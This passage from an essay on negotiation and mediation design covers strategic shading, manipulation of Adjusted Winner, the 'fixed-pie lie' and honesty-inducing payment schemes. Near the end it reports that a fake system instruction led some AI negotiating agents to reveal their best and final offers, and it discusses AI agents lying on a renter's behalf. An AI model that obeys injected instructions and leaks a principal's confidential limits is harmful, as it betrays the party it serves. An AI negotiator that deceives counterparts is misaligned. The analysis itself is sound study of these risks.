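In the rental, fix the length and the garden, so that only the price is open. Let $c$ be the lowest price the owner would accept and $v$ the highest the organiser would pay, each equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 1,800 euros. Both write down a price in secret, and if his offer is at least as high as her demand, they meet halfway. Honesty is a mistake here, because each can improve the price by shading. In the standard equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy, the relevant formulas are

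$$\text{demand} = 500 + \tfrac{2}{3}c, \qquad \text{offer} = 300 + \tfrac{2}{3}v$$

If she would accept 1,000 euros and he would pay 1,200, she demands 1,167 and he offers 1,100. They fail to agree, although any price between 1,000 and 1,200 would have suited both. They reach a deal only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 300 euros.

A mediator could make honesty the parties' best strategy by doing the shading for them. She would promise to recommend a rental only if the gap is at least 300 euros, and to set the price these formulas would have produced. But she would have to keep that promise even when she saw a gap of 200 euros. If the parties expected her to relent, they would start shading again.

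The theorem rules out a guarantee under any procedure, even one run by a wise mediator, but it doesn't mean that most negotiations fail. In this example, the average gain would be 200 euros if the rental took place whenever it should, and the mediator's rule achieves 169 euros.

Efficient trade is still possible when some of these conditions don't hold. If everyone knows that the owner would accept 1,000 euros and the organiser would pay at least 1,100, both would accept a fixed price of 1,050. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result also depends on quasi-linear utility. Without it, two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, if their wealth affects their choices enough, or if their private information makes little difference to how they value the outcome. For example, an organiser who dislikes risk has less reason to make a low offer and risk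 losing the hall.

Most negotiations also involve more than one item. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) studies two parties with two assets, where each party privately knows what each asset is worth to it alone and what both are worth together. It then matters who owns which asset at the start and whether the assets are worth more together, as the garden and the third day would be to the organiser if he wants one only with the other.

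### Copying the other side's points

A liar can use the other party's preferences in Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised for dividing goods between two people. Each person spreads 100 points over the goods, and each good goes to whoever gave it more points. The person with the higher total then hands over goods, or a share of one, until the totals are equal, starting with the good on which the two bids are proportionally closest.

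If both are honest, the result is Pareto optimal and neither would rather have the other's share. NYU gives the example of Carol and Bob, who are dividing two paintings:

| | Carol's true points | Bob's true points | Carol's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matisse | 75 | 25 | 26 |
| Picasso | 25 | 75 | 74 |

If both report honestly, each gets their favourite painting, worth 75 points to them. If Carol knows Bob's points, she can claim to like the Matisse only slightly more than he does. She still wins it, but she appears to have only 26 points to his 75, so he has to give her about a third of the Picasso. Her true total rises to 83.3 and his falls to 50.

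This requires accurate knowledge of the other party's values. Suppose Carol has misjudged Bob by five points, and he actually gives the Matisse 30 points and the Picasso 70. Because Carol reported only 26 points for the Matisse, she loses it and gets about 69% of the Picasso, which is worth 17 points to her. An honest report would have brought her 71.

Mutual deception can be just as bad. *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* (Salame, Pacuit and Parikh, 2005) describes a case in which Carol and Bob each know the other's points and each expects the other to be honest. Both use the same trick, and each ends up with the painting they like less, worth 25 of their true points. Salame and colleagues conclude that honesty is the only safe policy, though it may not be the best one.

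Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, show that an honest party always gets at least half of its total value, whatever the other party reports. They also find that lying does limited damage when the parties know each other's true points and reach an equilibrium. If one party may choose how to break ties, every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal by the true points and yields at least 75% of the total value that honesty would. But real parties rarely know each other's points exactly, and Aziz and colleagues leave that case to future work.

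A related procedure, Proportional Allocation, splits every good in proportion to the points each party gives it. If Bob is honest, Carol does best by being honest too, and each gets 62.5 points. That is 12.5 fewer than they would each get under Adjusted Winner if both were honest, because each gets a quarter of the painting that the other wants more.

### Lies in negotiation experiments

*Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (1993) lists bluffing, exaggeration and outright misrepresentation among the tactics that people commonly believe help negotiators succeed. It treats keeping quiet about one's preferences as prudent and misrepresenting them as more aggressive, but experiments show that the two can overlap.

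When both parties want the same thing on an issue, they often fail to notice, as in Thompson's simulations. A negotiator who does notice can exploit this. Suppose the owner and the organiser both want the workshop in May. The organiser says he would prefer June, then offers to accept May in return for 100 euros off.

In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) found that participants in a laboratory simulation misrepresented such a shared interest in 28% of their negotiations. Some lied actively, as in this example, while others waited for the other side to propose what both wanted and hid that they wanted it too. The tactic led to favourable results for those who used it, although their ambition predicted those results better than their accuracy in reading the other side. It was more common among self-interested people and less common when both parties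 realised that they wanted the same thing. A mediator who points out shared interests early therefore removes an opportunity to lie and also corrects a misunderstanding.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, looked for the most profitable lie that still makes a deal seem fair. For example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at 5 dollars, while she values each apple at 10 dollars and the oranges at nothing. An honest equal division gives him the oranges and one apple, so each gets 20 dollars' worth. If she instead claims to like all the fruit equally, she can propose that he take the oranges and she take the apples. Each then seems to get half of a 30-dollar basket, but he gets 15 dollars' worth and she gets 30.

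She has copied his preferences, as Carol copied Bob's. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie, because it fits the fixed-pie assumption that most negotiators start with. They cite a proof that it is the best possible lie when the liar knows how the other side ranks the issues, every issue can be divided to the same degree, and both sides expect an equal split.

They then showed 75 people a conversation with an imaginary partner about dividing fruit. The final offer was always the same:

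| What the partner had said about its preferences | Accepted the offer | Fairness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the same preferences as the participant | 88% | 3.73 |
| Told the truth | 58% | 2.81 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

The honest partner did badly because it revealed how much it was keeping for itself. The study doesn't show that an honest partner with a fairer offer would have done worse than the liar. The groups were also small, and nobody had anything at stake.

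A liar who doesn't know the other side's preferences has to ask, and people expect some information in return. If the woman falsely claims in return that she loves oranges, and then learns that the man dislikes them, she has to take the oranges or admit the lie. In a simulation with five issues, lying did better than honesty when the liar had asked only a few questions or had learned all of the other side's preferences, but honesty did better at some points in between.

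### Are reasons harder to fake than scores?

A mediator can't check a party's scores against outside evidence, but may be able to check the reasons she gives for them. Suppose a party reports that the step from 1,200 to 1,500 euros is worth four times as much to her as the step from 900 to 1,200, and the mediator asks why. She really needs the money for a roof repair costing 1,137 euros, which 1,200 would cover. To defend her report, she has to invent a more expensive repair, and the mediator can ask to see the builder's quote.

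A party's reason for wanting one term also affects how it should value other terms. If the organiser says he cares about keeping plants alive, he should welcome a clause that brings his group back in August. Someone who says it only to get the discount will probably find the clause a nuisance.

However, sharing reasons also helps a party lie. If the organiser's agent reads the owner's values card, it learns what would appeal to her, and a language model can invent a touching story about beans and schoolchildren in seconds. A party can also give a true reason but overstate how much it matters. For example, the owner can produce a real quote for the roof and still exaggerate how much she minds a third day.

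On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt put this objection to Edelman, predicting that a renter's agent would lie to improve the renter's chance of being accepted. Edelman agreed that lying is a serious problem when one side's gain is the other's loss, and suggested vetting and outside information. He was more interested in deals from which both sides can gain. In his example of the permaculture discount, the owner of the event space can believe the group because it has run permaculture workshops for years. Rutt replied that an agent could set up fake websites. Edelman thought the arrangement would work anyway in many cases. He agreed that reputation and vouching are necessary, but said that many other people are working on them and his institute concentrates on neglected problems.

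A long public record is good evidence of what a party values, and it is harder to fake than a statement. But Edelman's distinction doesn't remove the problem, because the fixed-pie lie works best when both sides can gain. Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two parties' rankings of five issues. When the parties could divide each issue freely, lying got a party more than honesty did in every case except where their interests really were opposed. The liar keeps the extra value that both parties would have shared if they had been honest. The permaculture discount creates a similar incentive, since people can save money by claiming to teach permaculture.

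Edelman and colleagues list two open questions: how agents could reveal their values without being exploited by others who falsely claim to have principles, and how to assess an AI negotiator's integrity. Their value-based commitments depend on the answers. Until someone answers both questions, a mediator should use a party's values to guide which terms to propose, and avoid giving discounts for the values alone.

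### A mediator who keeps secrets

If each party tells only the mediator what it wants, neither can copy the other's points. Carol's five-point error shows how much this helps. Confidentiality also protects honest parties. For example, the owner can admit to the mediator that she would accept 1,200 euros without the organiser using it against her.

The mediator must not tell either side what the other said, but her recommendations can also reveal it. If the owner may change her scores after seeing a recommendation, she can try different reports until she learns where the organiser will concede. The mediator should therefore collect a final report from each party before she recommends anything. This conflicts with the advice to ask the parties again about the winning deal. The mediator can do both if she asks only whether each party accepts the deal and whether anything is missing, and collects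 new reports from both if a new issue comes up.

Even perfect secrecy doesn't remove the reason to lie, because the owner gave her false scores to the mediator. Reporting 10 was risky because she didn't know the organiser's points, but reporting 27 helped her in one case and did no harm in the other. So confidentiality probably discourages large lies more than small ones.

An AI mediator may have an advantage over a human one because it can follow the rule about the 300-euro gap every time. A human who knows that a deal would leave the parties 200 euros better off in total will find it hard to say nothing. The parties need some way to check that the AI follows the rule, such as having an auditor inspect the program.

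Language models are less reliable at keeping secrets. In the warmth competition, a fake system instruction made some agents reveal their best and final offers. Stronger models may resist this trick, but an AI mediator would be a more tempting target because it would hold both sides' secrets.

A safer design gives each party its own interviewer, which has no access to the other party's answers. An ordinary program receives the scores and returns only a proposed deal. The auction proxies built by Huang and colleagues have a similar structure, but their tests with simulated bidders don't show what happens when a bidder tries to mislead her own proxy.

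### Checking claims and relying on reputation

Verification works for factual claims. The owner can show the choir's written offer, which matters because a party can also change the Nash product by exaggerating its fallback. The organiser can give the names of earlier hosts. But each check takes time, and a party may have good reasons to keep a document private, in which case showing it only to the mediator helps.

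The parties can make some claims about the future checkable by including them in the deal. The organiser could pay a deposit of 200 euros, which the owner returns in September if the beds are alive. This costs him little if he means to water them. Edelman's institute has proposed a similar arrangement for markets, in which an intermediary would pay suppliers according to how much their customers benefit. But somebody has to judge the result, and an honest organiser could lose his deposit because of a hailstorm.

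A party's choices can show how much it cares about something, which no document can. Gratch and colleagues suggest making a counteroffer that should be worth the same to the other side if its claims are true. The man could offer to take the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she likes all fruit equally, she has no reason to object.

The owner falsely scores 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open at 60 points, and 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open at 50. Her true scores are 60 and 70. If the mediator offers her a choice between the two deals, she must either contradict her report or take the deal she likes less. This test works only if the mediator might actually carry out her choice. Doing so can leave the organiser much worse off, because the first deal is worth only 25 points to the organiser and the second is worth 80.

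Reputation can deter parties from lying if they expect to deal with each other again, or if future partners will hear about the lie. This works only if people can't easily abandon their identities and somebody eventually discovers the lie. A local organiser who lets the beds die will find it harder to book the next garden, while an agent that anyone can restart under a new name has less to lose.

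Ratings from the other side may also fail to expose a skilled liar. In the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, participants trusted the lying partner about as much as the honest one and thought its offer fairer, so a system that collected their ratings would have recommended the liar. Cruder tricks are easier to punish. The agents that fell for the fake instruction rated its sender near the bottom. To catch the fixed-pie lie, a reputation system would have to compare what parties claimed with what they did later, for instance by checking whether an organiser who presented May as a concession books May every year.

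### Paying for honesty

A mediator with money to spend can make honesty each party's best strategy. The owner states the lowest price she would accept, and the organiser states the highest he would pay. If his figure is higher, the rental goes ahead, she receives the amount he stated, he pays the amount she stated, and the mediator covers the difference. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Overstating her minimum can't raise what the owner receives and can only lose her a rental she would have wanted. Similarly, understating his maximum can't lower what the organiser pays and can only lose him a rental he would have wanted.

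If her limit is 1,000 euros and his is 1,200, she receives 1,200 and he pays 1,000, so an outsider has to add 200 euros, which is the entire gain from the rental. When each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 600 to 1,800 euros, the subsidy averages 200 euros per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite show how to calculate the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible, and in this example it is also 200 euros on average.

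The mediator can't recover the money by charging each party 100 euros to take part. An owner who wouldn't accept less than 1,700 euros expects to gain only about 4 euros from the procedure, so she would stay away. The parties could also cheat the sponsor together. If he states 1,800 euros and she states 600, the sponsor pays 1,200 euros for them to share.

A fixed price needs no sponsor. The mediator names 1,200 euros before hearing from anyone, and each party says yes or no. Neither can change the price by lying, so both may as well be honest. These are the results for the same range of limits:

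| Procedure | Average gain from the rental | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that reward honesty | 200 euros | 200 euros |
| A deal only if the gap is at least 300 euros | 169 euros | none |
| Fixed price of 1,200 euros | 150 euros | none |

The second procedure does better than the fixed price, but it requires the mediator to know how likely the different limits are and each party to expect the other to be honest. The fixed price requires neither, although a badly chosen price would prevent many good deals. If the owner would accept 900 euros and the organiser would pay 1,100, they would make no deal at a fixed price of 1,200.

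All three procedures also require each party to state its limit in money. An owner who would never trade her roses has no such figure. A mediator who offers to pay her for stating one honestly may offend her, as offers of money offended the absolutists in the sacred-values experiments.
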